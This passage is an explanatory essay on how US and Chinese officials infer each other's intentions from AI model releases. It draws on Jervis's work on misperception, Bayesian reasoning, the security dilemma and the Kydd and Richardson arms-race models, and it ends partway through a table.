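# How the United States and China read each other's AI model releases, and the risk of an escalating spiral

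## What a model release shows a rival government, and who reads it

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence and secret police agency, published an article about the risks of artificial intelligence. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

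Private companies made both models, yet Chen went on to write about what "some countries and organizations" could now do to China's critical infrastructure. American officials do the same with Chinese models. When the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, wrote that the release "signals growing depth in the PRC's AI sector". How do officials come to treat a company's product launch as evidence about a nation, and then about what that nation intends?

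Judgments about a model's capabilities get mixed up with judgments about a state's intentions. Testers can measure the capabilities, at least roughly, but no test of a model measures what a state would do with them. How officials infer intentions from capabilities depends a good deal on what a release lets them see.

### Four ways to release a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model, so types of release differ mainly in who gets the file.

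Model rankings change quickly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models, put Kimi K3 third in the world just after its launch in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The American government also has its own category, the "covered frontier model", which an executive order created in June 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that a classified test of hacking ability decides which models fall into it. A foreign official therefore cannot look up the threshold.

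A capability release is any act that shows others what a model can do. In an open-weights release, anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from open source, where the developer also releases the training data and code. American companies usually offer public access, keeping the model on their own servers and letting people use it through a website or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. In a restricted release, only chosen users get access. The company usually chooses them, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. Sometimes a company announces a model but withholds it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the full version of GPT-2, a text generator it thought too easy to misuse, and published it nine months later.

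| Form of release | What a foreign government can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The model itself, including its size, its design and its behaviour with safeguards stripped out; scores it can check on its own machines | Training data; part of the computing bill |
| Public access by website or API | Price; scores; behaviour with safeguards on; any safety report | Weights, training data, computing power; behaviour with safeguards off |
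| Restricted release | The scores and safety report the company chooses to publish | Nearly everything above, plus most of the users and their purposes |
| Announced but withheld | The announcement and a few selected results | Whether the results hold up; how close the model is to use |

Companies also combine the two approaches, opening a model to users first and releasing its weights later. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on July 16, 2026 and promised the weights by July 27. It launched a successor, K3.1 Pro, the same way in late October, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, objected that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until the weights arrived. This is slightly overstated, because Artificial Analysis had already scored the model, as *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported. Still, outsiders who test a model on the company's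 servers are testing whatever the company chooses to run there.

Government testers faced the same limit when CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examined Kimi K3 in the days before its weights were released. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's hosting setup allowed them to run only some of their hacking tests. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability therefore rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

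The same testers ran the American models with the safeguards switched off, using access that the big American developers give CAISI but not the public. Chinese evaluators have no comparable arrangement, so the two governments have very unequal access to each other's models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on September 1, 2026 the top four models on Artificial Analysis's index were closed and the next four were open. The leading open-weight models are Chinese. American officials can examine the inner workings of China's best-known models privately and for as long as they like. Chinese officials who want to study Claude or GPT have to send queries to an American company's servers, if the company accepts them as customers. Chinese researchers have argued that a serious safety assessment requires access to the system under assessment. The Asia Society analysis warns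 that people in Washington can easily hear that argument as a bid for American technology.

### What stays hidden

Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. A government can run a rival's model for months and still not know what its developers trained it on.

Model weights come with no list of what went into them, which matters to a rival government because some of the training material may come from its own country's models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Reuters went through more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents to work out how Chinese developers do this with American models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

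Outsiders can estimate the computing power used to train some models better than others. The research institute Epoch AI's model database, with data to December 2025, lists this computing power as unknown or speculative for most API-only models. For open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1, it gives estimates rated "confident" or "likely". The developer's nationality makes little difference. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has a confident estimate, while Alibaba's API-only Qwen3-Max has a speculative one.

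A model's weights give outsiders only part of what they need to estimate the computation used to train it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each fragment of text (a token) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Anyone with the weights can count N, but not D. Epoch AI estimates that one of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, which uses 22 billion parameters per token, took 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train. By the rule, that implies about 36 trillion tokens, a kind of figure for which outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer. The rule also leaves out the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that comes after the main run. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro received substantially more of this than its predecessor.

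A model's price is easy to see but hard to interpret. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one text comparison while costing 40% less. When CAISI compared DeepSeek's V4 with a cheap American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on seven benchmarks, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the task. A low price could reflect clever engineering, thin margins or state subsidies, so an official who already suspects a subsidy can't rule it out from the price alone.

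Some of a company's work is also out of public view. A developer may disclose that it has a defence contract, but it will not publish what soldiers do with the model. The Asia Society analysis reports that since April 2024 the US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk in a Top Secret setting. Washington regards this as a safety measure, but it is hard to tell from abroad whether such work is for safety or part of a closer national-security partnership. According to the same analysis, close work between the government and the labs can strengthen a belief in Beijing that American labs are becoming part of the national-security state.

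### Who does the reading

CAISI is the U.S. office formally responsible for reading Chinese releases. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international AI competition, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Its reports cover more than the models themselves. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, CAISI (2026) noted that researchers from Tsinghua University founded the firm, and that its market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion since it went public in Hong Kong in January.

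CAISI can make recommendations but cannot issue orders. It does not issue licenses, and its access to American models depends on voluntary agreements. In June 2026 administration officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations while they implemented the new executive order, although the Kimi K3 assessment appeared in July.

The American officials with more power mostly know less about models. At the White House, the Office of the National Cyber Director helped draft the June order and has pushed to lead on frontier models, though its staff specialise in network defence. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, runs the trade negotiations that produced a planned AI dialogue with China. Another part of the Commerce Department controls exports. The National Security Agency breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, so it has the skill to judge a model as a weapon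 and a professional reason to do so. Members of Congress, who write the laws on what China may buy, do no testing and learn about releases from hearings, agency reports and the press.

China has the same split. No Chinese agency has both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results, a problem the Asia Society analysis calls an "expertise-authority gap". The closest Chinese counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and institutes. Some of its members test models, but the network itself does not.

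The channels for security warnings work better. The Cyberspace Administration, which published Chen's article in its journal, regulates online content and registers AI services. It answers to a party commission on which Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, holds a post. According to the Asia Society analysis, threat assessments from that system should reach the top leadership quickly. The Ministry of State Security covers espionage and cyberattacks. The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls and other trade measures, though higher-ranking bodies can overrule it. The military has its own channel through small technology teams in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an, which since 2018 have watched for commercial breakthroughs and passed them to military users. If this account is right, an alarming report on an American model will probably reach Xi's circle sooner than a careful technical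 one, though this is an inference from how these bodies are organised, and outsiders cannot check it.

Companies release models to win customers, impress investors or get ahead of competitors, and they may give little thought to how a foreign security ministry will interpret a release. But both governments have some involvement in releases, which gives foreign officials some excuse for treating them as state decisions. China requires AI services for the public to pass a government security review and register before launch, so an American official can reason that Beijing allowed the release. The June order asks American developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, so a Chinese official can reason the same way about Washington. Neither arrangement shows that the state asked for the model or has plans for it.

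### How far apart the two countries are

At the end of 2026 American companies are ahead, by about three months on the measure most favorable to China and probably by more. On December 3 the strongest Chinese model, K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an Artificial Analysis index built for comparisons over time, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An American model had first reached the Chinese score 93 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. On the same firm's main index, the Chinese model trailed 47 to 65 in December and ranked twelfth, according to the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). CAISI, whose tests include some with questions developers cannot have trained on, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind in May. For 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months, with a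 range of four to fourteen. In hacking, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trails the best closed models by six to seven months, according to Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Other figures from the same year make the gap look almost closed. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October and called that the lowest on record. Since the April figure was lower, the two presumably use different scales. When all the top models nearly pass a test, a small percentage gap can hide a large difference on harder work. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in late October around harder software and research tasks, with more unpublished questions, and K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place to twelfth although the model had not changed. 祁 thought the new tests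 fairer, despite having every reason to complain.

The lag may also grow. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). All these measurements cover only public models, and Raschka points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

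A lag measured in months also doesn't show where the capability came from. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, made with domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through means such as distillation and smuggled chips. A three-month lag that Chinese labs could hold on their own is very different from one that depends on American models they may soon be unable to reach, but the published scores are consistent with both.

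## How governments infer intentions from capabilities

Officials have to infer what a rival government will do with its AI from what they can observe, and a released model is one of the easiest things to observe. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) described a state's intentions as the ways it feels it will act in a wide range of future situations. He noted that these usually aren't detailed plans, and that leaders may not know themselves what they would do. There may therefore be no secret document that would settle the question.

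### One inference, worked through

Suppose an official thinks the rival state is one of two kinds. A hostile rival wants powerful AI so that it can coerce other countries. A merely commercial rival has companies that want customers and a government that wants economic growth. The official starts with a prior, which is the probability she gives to hostility before any news arrives. Then a company in the rival state releases a powerful model. To learn anything from this she needs two more numbers: how likely such a release would be from a hostile rival, and how likely it would be from a commercial one. Bayes' rule turns the three numbers into a revised belief:

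P(hostile, given the release) = P(release, if hostile) × P(hostile) ÷ P(release)

P(release) is the overall chance of seeing the release, whether the rival is hostile or commercial. Suppose the prior probability that the rival is hostile is 0.3, and that a hostile rival would release such a model with probability 0.9 and a commercial rival with probability 0.8. P(release) is then (0.9 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.27 + 0.56 = 0.83, and the revised belief that the rival is hostile is 0.27 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.33. The release should barely change her belief, because either kind of rival would probably have made it.

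Now suppose she wrongly thinks a commercial rival would release such a model with probability only 0.3. The commercial route then contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, P(release) falls to 0.48, and her probability that the rival is hostile rises to about 0.56. She now thinks the rival is more likely hostile than not, although she saw the same release and did the arithmetic correctly.

The damage grows if the mistake persists from one release to the next. Every row below uses the same prior of 0.3 and the same 0.9 for a hostile rival.

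| Assumed chance that a commercial rival would release the model | Belief in hostility after one release | After three releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

The last column overstates the evidence because it counts each release separately. Companies often launch a model because a competitor has just launched one, so three releases in a month may provide little more information than one.

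Bayes' rule also requires that if a release makes the official more suspicious, the absence of a release must make her less suspicious. On the correct figures, the absence of a release would lower her belief in hostility from 0.3 to about 0.18. An official who would grow more suspicious whether the rival's companies launched a model, held it back or never built it isn't learning anything from what they do.

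The numbers are invented, and real rivals can have hostile and commercial motives at once, but the example shows where an official's inference can go wrong. The official may have thought carefully about what a hostile state would do but barely considered what an ordinary one would do in the same position. A security ministry employs many people who study the rival's military and probably few who know why a startup with investors to please would give its model away.

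### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence about a state. Signals are statements or acts that a government uses to project an image. A dishonest government can send most of them as easily as an honest one. Indices are evidence that observers trust because it seems too closely tied to the actor to fake. A profile in the journal *PS*, *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, also treats evidence as an index if it would be too costly for the actor to fake.

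A foreign minister's promise that his country will use AI peacefully is a signal, while a hacking score that foreign testers measured on their own machines, using weights they downloaded, is an index. The developer might hide an ability from the testers, but it can't fake one that the model lacks.

A high score on a hacking test is good evidence that a model can find ways into computer networks. It is evidence that the developer's government plans to use the model that way only to the extent that a peaceful government would be less likely to have such a model in its territory. Any country with strong AI companies will have one sooner or later, because finding security holes takes much of the same programming skill that customers pay for. A peaceful government is therefore almost as likely to have one as a government planning attacks, so the score is weak evidence of intent.

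Some scholars think capabilities reveal more than this. John Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism holds that leaders can't be sure of each other's aims, so they must assume the worst and watch their rivals' power. Charles Glaser argues that a military buildup can reasonably convince others that a state is more dangerous than they thought. His argument works fairly well for tanks, which cost a lot and are of little use to a state that feels safe. It works less well for general-purpose AI models, because companies build them to make money. It would apply better to a model trained with government money to break into foreign power grids, because a rival with only commercial aims would have much less reason to build one.

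Capabilities can also change a rival's behavior without changing its goals. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo distinguishes between expansionist states, which are determined to extend their power, status quo states, which want to keep what they have, and opportunistic states, which would like more but hold back when expansion looks too difficult or risky. A better hacking model makes expansion easier and less risky. An official facing an opportunistic rival therefore has good reason to track its models closely, even if no release changes her view of its motives.

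Whether something counts as an index also depends on the observer's theory of how states work. In Yarhi-Milo's example, only an observer who believes that governments start wars to distract their citizens will treat social unrest in a rival country as a sign of coming aggression. Similarly, a launch by Moonshot is an index of Communist Party policy only to someone who thinks the party decides what Moonshot launches.

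### Four misreadings

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) is the standard catalogue of the mistakes leaders make about each other, many of which he had already set out in his 1968 paper. Four of these mistakes are closely relevant to model releases.

People tend to fit news into what they already believe. Jervis cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some with the wrong colour for their suit. People took longer to recognise the odd cards, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Jervis doesn't regard this habit as simply irrational, since nobody could hold a theory for long if every awkward fact overturned it. He notes that Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi move to his own theory much as Neville Chamberlain did, and that Churchill's theory happened to be right. People go wrong when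 they count a fact as support for their view although it fits another view just as well. In 1940 the British and the Norwegians both detected German ships heading toward Norway. They expected the ships to try to break out into the Atlantic, and the course matched that, but it also matched the invasion of Norway that followed.

For example, an American official who believes that Beijing wants to ruin American AI companies might take a Chinese lab's free release of its weights as proof. But a small lab that lacked the chips to serve millions of users, and wanted programmers abroad to notice it, would have published its weights too. The official may never consider this. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes in its review of the 1976 book that people ordinarily don't examine their basic beliefs until shocks or unpleasant choices force them to.

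Observers also see a rival as more centralised and deliberate than it is. According to Jervis, this is because they see the finished policy and know little of the quarrels, accidents and disobedience that went into it. They then imagine a rational plan that would explain it, although they know that no such plan would explain their own government's behaviour. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa provoked each other without much regard for instructions, and each government tended to assume that the other's agents were following official policy.

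In a hypothetical case, two American companies launch models with strong hacking capabilities in the same week that Washington tightens its rules on chip exports, and an analyst in Beijing reports a coordinated offensive. But one company had rushed its launch to spoil the other's, and the export rule had been stuck in review for a year. Believing in a coordinated plan leads the analyst to underestimate how likely these events would be without hostile intent, for example by putting the probability at 0.3 when it should be 0.8. The size of this error will differ between the two countries because China's government has more control over its companies than the US government has over American ones.

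A third habit is to overestimate one's own importance in a rival's decisions. Leaders credit their own influence when a rival does something welcome, but when it does something harmful, they tend to think it meant to harm them and to blame its character, forgetting that it may be reacting to something they did. Suppose a Chinese lab postpones a model and American officials conclude that their chip controls are working. Two months later the lab publishes the model's weights, and the same officials call it an attack on American companies. The lab may have postponed the model because a training run failed, and published the weights because the chip controls had left it too few machines to serve paying users. The officials would then have taken credit for a delay they didn't cause and missed that their own controls had contributed to the release.

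Finally, governments assume that their own peaceful aims are obvious. Jervis quotes the historian Herbert Butterfield's observation that you know you mean the other party no harm, but the other party cannot see inside your mind. Getting past this takes unusual detachment. In 1907 Thomas Sanderson, a retired British diplomat, suggested that to foreigners the Empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe", screaming whenever anyone came near. Few of his countrymen agreed. People who have worked for months on a decision are especially prone to the error, because they know what to look for in it. To take one more invented example, an American company might hold back a dangerous model, lend it to a few defenders so that they can patch their systems, and brief the government. After many careful meetings, its staff would think the plan plainly defensive, while an observer in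 Beijing would see a secret weapon that no Chinese users had been given.

### The Pelosi visit

Researchers have rarely been able to ask Americans and Chinese about the same events and compare the answers. *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Scobell, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares American and Chinese accounts of the months around the August 2022 visit by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Beijing, which claims Taiwan, objected strongly to the trip and responded with large military exercises. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which Congress founded, interviewed more than a dozen American policymakers and analysts, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a government-affiliated think tank, interviewed about as many Chinese ones. Both teams gave interviewees the same timeline and asked which events were signals and whether the signals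 had worked.

President Biden and Xi Jinping spoke by phone on July 28, five days before Pelosi landed in Taiwan. Some Chinese interviewees believed the two sides must already have agreed that she wouldn't go, or the call would not have taken place. Their reasoning was sound except that it treated a call without an agreement as almost impossible. Other Chinese interviewees thought the leaders were talking because they expected the visit and wanted to limit the damage. Some Americans thought Biden had made it clear that he would do nothing to stop her.

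Several of Jervis's errors appear in the interviews. The American side thought Beijing had failed to grasp that a president can't order the Speaker to stay at home, although some wondered whether this was "willful ignorance". But some Chinese interviewees fully accepted that Biden couldn't control Congress. Others argued that presidents have real leverage over it, and the Shanghai team cited Bill Clinton's personal lobbying of undecided members over trade with China. Part of this apparent misperception is therefore a disagreement about how much influence a president has. The USIP team also thought that some people in Beijing had attributed American officials' remarks about the trip to Chinese pressure, which may have raised false hopes that Pelosi would cancel.

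Interviewees on each side mostly missed the other's gestures of restraint. On August 4 Washington announced that it was postponing a missile test to avoid raising tensions, but the Chinese interviewees didn't recognise this as a signal until Americans explained it at an unofficial meeting. On August 10 Beijing published a white paper on Taiwan that some Chinese interviewees regarded as reassurance. Most of the Americans overlooked it, and one took it as a hardening of China's position.

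In *China-US Policy Signaling and Perceptions*, an interview with Mercy Kuo, Carla Freeman and Andrew Scobell of the American team described a more general difference. The Americans tended to treat Chinese actions as separate moves and miss the pattern of escalation, while the Chinese looked for a strategy behind each American statement. If officials read AI releases the same way, a run of unconnected American launches would worry Beijing more than a run of Chinese launches would worry Washington. This is a guess, since the study covered a different subject. The study was also small, its interviews took place after everybody knew how the event had ended, and the Chinese interviewees may have had reasons to stay close to the official line.

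### Leaders and analysts look at different things

The phone call shows how much weight people put on direct contact between leaders. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Yarhi-Milo found that Western leaders also put great weight on such contact, while their intelligence services put much less. She studied British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. According to a companion article, she went through more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. For each case she checked whether views of the rival's intentions changed with its armaments or with its behaviour, and then looked at the reasons people gave at the time.

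Leaders judged a rival's intentions by its conduct and by vivid personal impressions, and chose among these according to what they already believed. Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and came away thinking he was a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Reagan repeatedly cited his private talks with Mikhail Gorbachev as a reason to trust Soviet aims. In February 1978 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, and left out Soviet weapons. Carter's advisers drew opposite conclusions from the same acts. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Carter decided Moscow was bent on expansion, partly because he felt the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had personally deceived him. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the invasion was mainly defensive and never changed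 his mind.

American intelligence agencies and the British Chiefs of Staff inferred a rival's aims mainly from the size and growth of its forces. Yarhi-Milo argues that agencies put most of their effort into tracking arsenals because arsenals are trackable, and then rely on the expertise they have. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, said that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". Agencies that reasoned this way could be slow to correct their views. Reagan and his secretary of state had changed their view of Soviet intentions by mid-1988, but the agencies did not revise theirs until mid-1989. The reasoning could also be circular, since analysts used assumptions about Soviet aims to project future Soviet forces and then inferred Soviet aims from the projections.

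Yarhi-Milo studied only observers who worked for Western democracies, because the archives of other states are too thin for this kind of work. In the British case, political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job, which partly explains why the Chiefs of Staff kept to counting military forces. It is therefore uncertain how far the pattern holds in Beijing. If it does hold in both capitals, security agencies will judge a rival's aims largely from its models' test scores, while presidents will judge them from summits and striking events. AlphaGo's televised defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was vivid in Yarhi-Milo's sense, unlike a table of benchmark results. Leaders and agencies could then be wrong about the same release for unrelated reasons, and a better technical assessment would correct only some of the mistakes.

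### Is it safer to assume the worst?

Many officials would reply that they should err on the side of caution rather than aim for accuracy, because wrongly treating a rival as dangerous wastes some money, while wrongly treating it as harmless may lose a war. Jervis thinks leaders overestimate others' hostility more often than they underestimate it, but he accepts that correcting this bias might not serve them, because the consequences of each error matter as well as its probability.

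Guarding against a rival is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, where p is the probability that the rival is hostile, M is the harm from failing to guard against a hostile rival (a miss), and F is the harm from guarding against a harmless one (a false alarm). At the 0.33 of the earlier example, guarding is worthwhile once a miss does a little more than twice as much harm as a false alarm. A miss that allowed an attack on power grids or hospitals could easily do far more harm than that. So an official who thinks the rival is probably harmless can still be right to order precautions.

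But this is a reason to take precautions, not to raise her estimate of p. If she raises p because mistakes are harmful and then weighs the harm as well, she counts it twice. Suppose a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Guarding then makes sense only when p is above 0.4. At 0.33 she should hold off, but the mistaken estimate of 0.56 would lead her to guard.

The harm from wrongly assuming the worst about a rival depends on how an official responds. Patching hospital software does little harm if the rival turns out to pose no threat, and it frightens nobody. Cutting the rival off from chips, or racing to build an offensive hacking model, does much more, partly because the rival may become a threat in response. Michael Swaine (2022), writing about Taiwan for the Quincy Institute, argues that Washington and Beijing each take the other's deterrent moves as confirmation of their worst suspicions.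 An official who ignores that reaction will underestimate the harm of assuming the worst.

People who favour assuming the worst usually point to the 1930s, when the optimists were disastrously wrong. The most far-sighted pessimist in the British government was Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, who had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler meant to overturn the order in Eastern Europe. Yarhi-Milo recounts that he based this on Hitler's writings, the regime's speeches and broadcasts, and what Germany had already done. The Chiefs of Staff, judging by the pace of German rearmament, estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

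## How misreading can feed an arms race, and when it does not

When an official acts against a rival country, that country's officials have to interpret her action. If she cuts off their access to advanced chips, they have to decide whether she wants to protect her own country or keep theirs weak, and they are as likely to get it wrong as she was. She then treats their response as new evidence. This exchange can die down or get worse with each round.

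### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that a person who puts bars on the windows alarms only criminals. States rarely have that option, because an army or navy that protects one country can usually hurt another. Many steps a state takes to feel safer therefore make others less safe, a problem scholars call the security dilemma. No world government can enforce a promise of good behaviour, and leaders who mean to keep their promises can't bind their successors.

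The security dilemma can turn two states against each other even if both are content with the status quo. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this as a game, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents it with simple payoffs. Each state either arms or holds back, without knowing what the other will do.

| Outcome | Payoff to a state that seeks only security | Payoff to a greedy state |
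|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It arms, the rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both arm | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back, the rival arms | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a security seeker thinks there is a probability t that its rival is also a security seeker and will hold back, and otherwise expects the rival to arm. Holding back earns it 2t − (1 − t), or 3t − 1, on average, while arming earns it t, so it should hold back only if t is above one half. Two peaceful states that each put t at 0.4 will both arm and get 0 each instead of 2. Each will then see the other arming, as it feared.

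Officials make this worse when they don't realise that they are in a security dilemma. In a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a country planning aggression had any reason to fear the alliance. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to NATO would be evidence of Soviet aggression. Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the Persian border with Afghanistan, which compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did, but not if neither did. An official today who compares only "we lead in AI" with "they lead in AI" similarly leaves out the possibility that neither country races for the lead.

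### Two models with opposite advice

In his 1976 book, Jervis described two ways states can end up in conflict. In the spiral model, both states mainly want security. One threatens or punishes the other in the hope of better behaviour, but the other becomes frightened or angry and more hostile. The first then decides it was too lenient. In the deterrence model, one state really is an aggressor. Its opponent makes concessions to satisfy it, but the aggressor concludes that threats work and demands more. It may also ignore the opponent's later warnings and go too far.

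*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout for a course on American foreign policy, shows the practical difficulty. In the spiral model, threats cause the trouble and conciliation is the remedy, while the deterrence model reverses these roles.

Suppose Washington tightens its chip controls after a strong Chinese release, and Beijing responds by spending heavily on its own chip industry. If Beijing mainly wants security, the controls caused the spending, and tighter controls will cause more of it. If Beijing wants to dominate its neighbours, it would have spent the money anyway, and looser controls would only help it. Both explanations fit the facts, so officials have to judge which kind of state they face before choosing a policy. Glaser (2024) makes the same point about China and Russia in *Fear Factor*. The standard advice for dealing with a greedy state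 is to build up military advantages, show resolve and weaken it economically, but he argues that an insecure state calls for more careful handling.

The MIT handout suggests that an aggressor that knows its own aims will take a concession as weakness, but one that sincerely believes it is the injured party may not. It also suggests that concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, because a strong rival is more likely to think its threats worked, and when the thing conceded helps the rival take more later. Both conditions apply to the dispute over AI chips, since China is strong and can use the chips to train future models. So even an American official who favours the spiral model has reason to look for ways to reassure Beijing without giving it computing power.

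Watching the rival more closely may not settle which model applies. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) wrote that hope of gain and fear of loss can lead to the same hostile acts. He argued that if behaviour alone were enough to tell these motives apart, states would presumably recognise a security dilemma and try to deal with it. He looked to the archives for better evidence, but expected scholars to keep disagreeing even then.

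He also described a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety but can't both have it, for example because each feels safe only with the larger army. Reassurance can't solve that. The AI rivalry would be of this kind if both governments believed that the first country to build AI far more capable than humans would dominate the other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts expect this, but the three think China does not yet appear bent on such a race.

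### How a peaceful state can stand out

A spiral can develop even when everyone reasons well. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) models two states, each unsure whether the other is greedy and whether the other fears it. A security seeker that trusts its rival doesn't need to build weapons, while fearful and greedy states build, so an unbiased observer would become somewhat more suspicious of any state that builds. Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception, and distinguishes them from tragic spirals, which come from real competition for security. Teaching officials to read each other better would do much less to stop a tragic spiral.

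Glaser and Kydd nevertheless think that a peaceful state can often distinguish itself from a greedy one. A greedy state loses more by holding back, because it gives up a chance to exploit its rival that a peaceful state doesn't want. A state can therefore show peaceful motives by cutting its forces, passing up easy chances to expand, or investing mainly in defence.

The gesture has to carry the right amount of risk. In Kydd's later model, the states play the game above twice, with different stakes in the first round. Suppose t is only 0.2, so each state thinks its rival is probably greedy. With the payoffs in the table, restraint in the first round distinguishes peaceful states from greedy ones if the first-round stakes are between 0.4 and about 0.67 times the second-round stakes. If they are lower, a greedy state will also hold back, because it loses little now and can exploit its rival's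 trust later. If they are higher, a peaceful state is too afraid to hold back.

Kydd proved that such a range always exists, however low the initial trust, but it can be very narrow. At t = 0.1 it runs only from 0.2 to 0.25, and real governments can't measure stakes that finely. Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory and found that restraint built trust and worked best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted. But the effects were much smaller than in the model, peaceful players still often ended up competing, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder. The players were individuals in a game, so the result is only suggestive for governments, but it casts doubt on Kydd's claim that initial distrust needn't be an obstacle.

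### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who also studied war, described an arms race with two equations, in which x is one state's level of arms and y is its rival's.

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The left side is the rate at which a state's arms are growing or shrinking. The number k is how strongly the state reacts to its rival's arms, and a is how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The constant g, often called grievance, would make the state arm even if its rival had nothing. In the general version each state has its own values, but equal ones make the behaviour easier to see.

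Arms levels stop changing when both rates are zero. If both sides have the same a, k and g, that happens at x = y = g ÷ (a − k), provided a is greater than k. This stability condition means that cost must restrain each side more than its rival's arms provoke it. If a = 0.5, k = 0.3 and g = 1, both sides settle at 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5.

If each side overestimates the other's arms by 1, it reacts to y + 1 instead of y. This has the same effect as raising g from 1 to 1.3, and both sides settle at 6.5. The misreading leaves both with permanently more arms than they would otherwise have chosen, but the race still stops. If k rises to 0.6, which is more than a, both levels grow without limit. The table shows each side's arms in the three cases, if both start from zero and the rates are yearly.

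| Case | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, k = 0.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5 |
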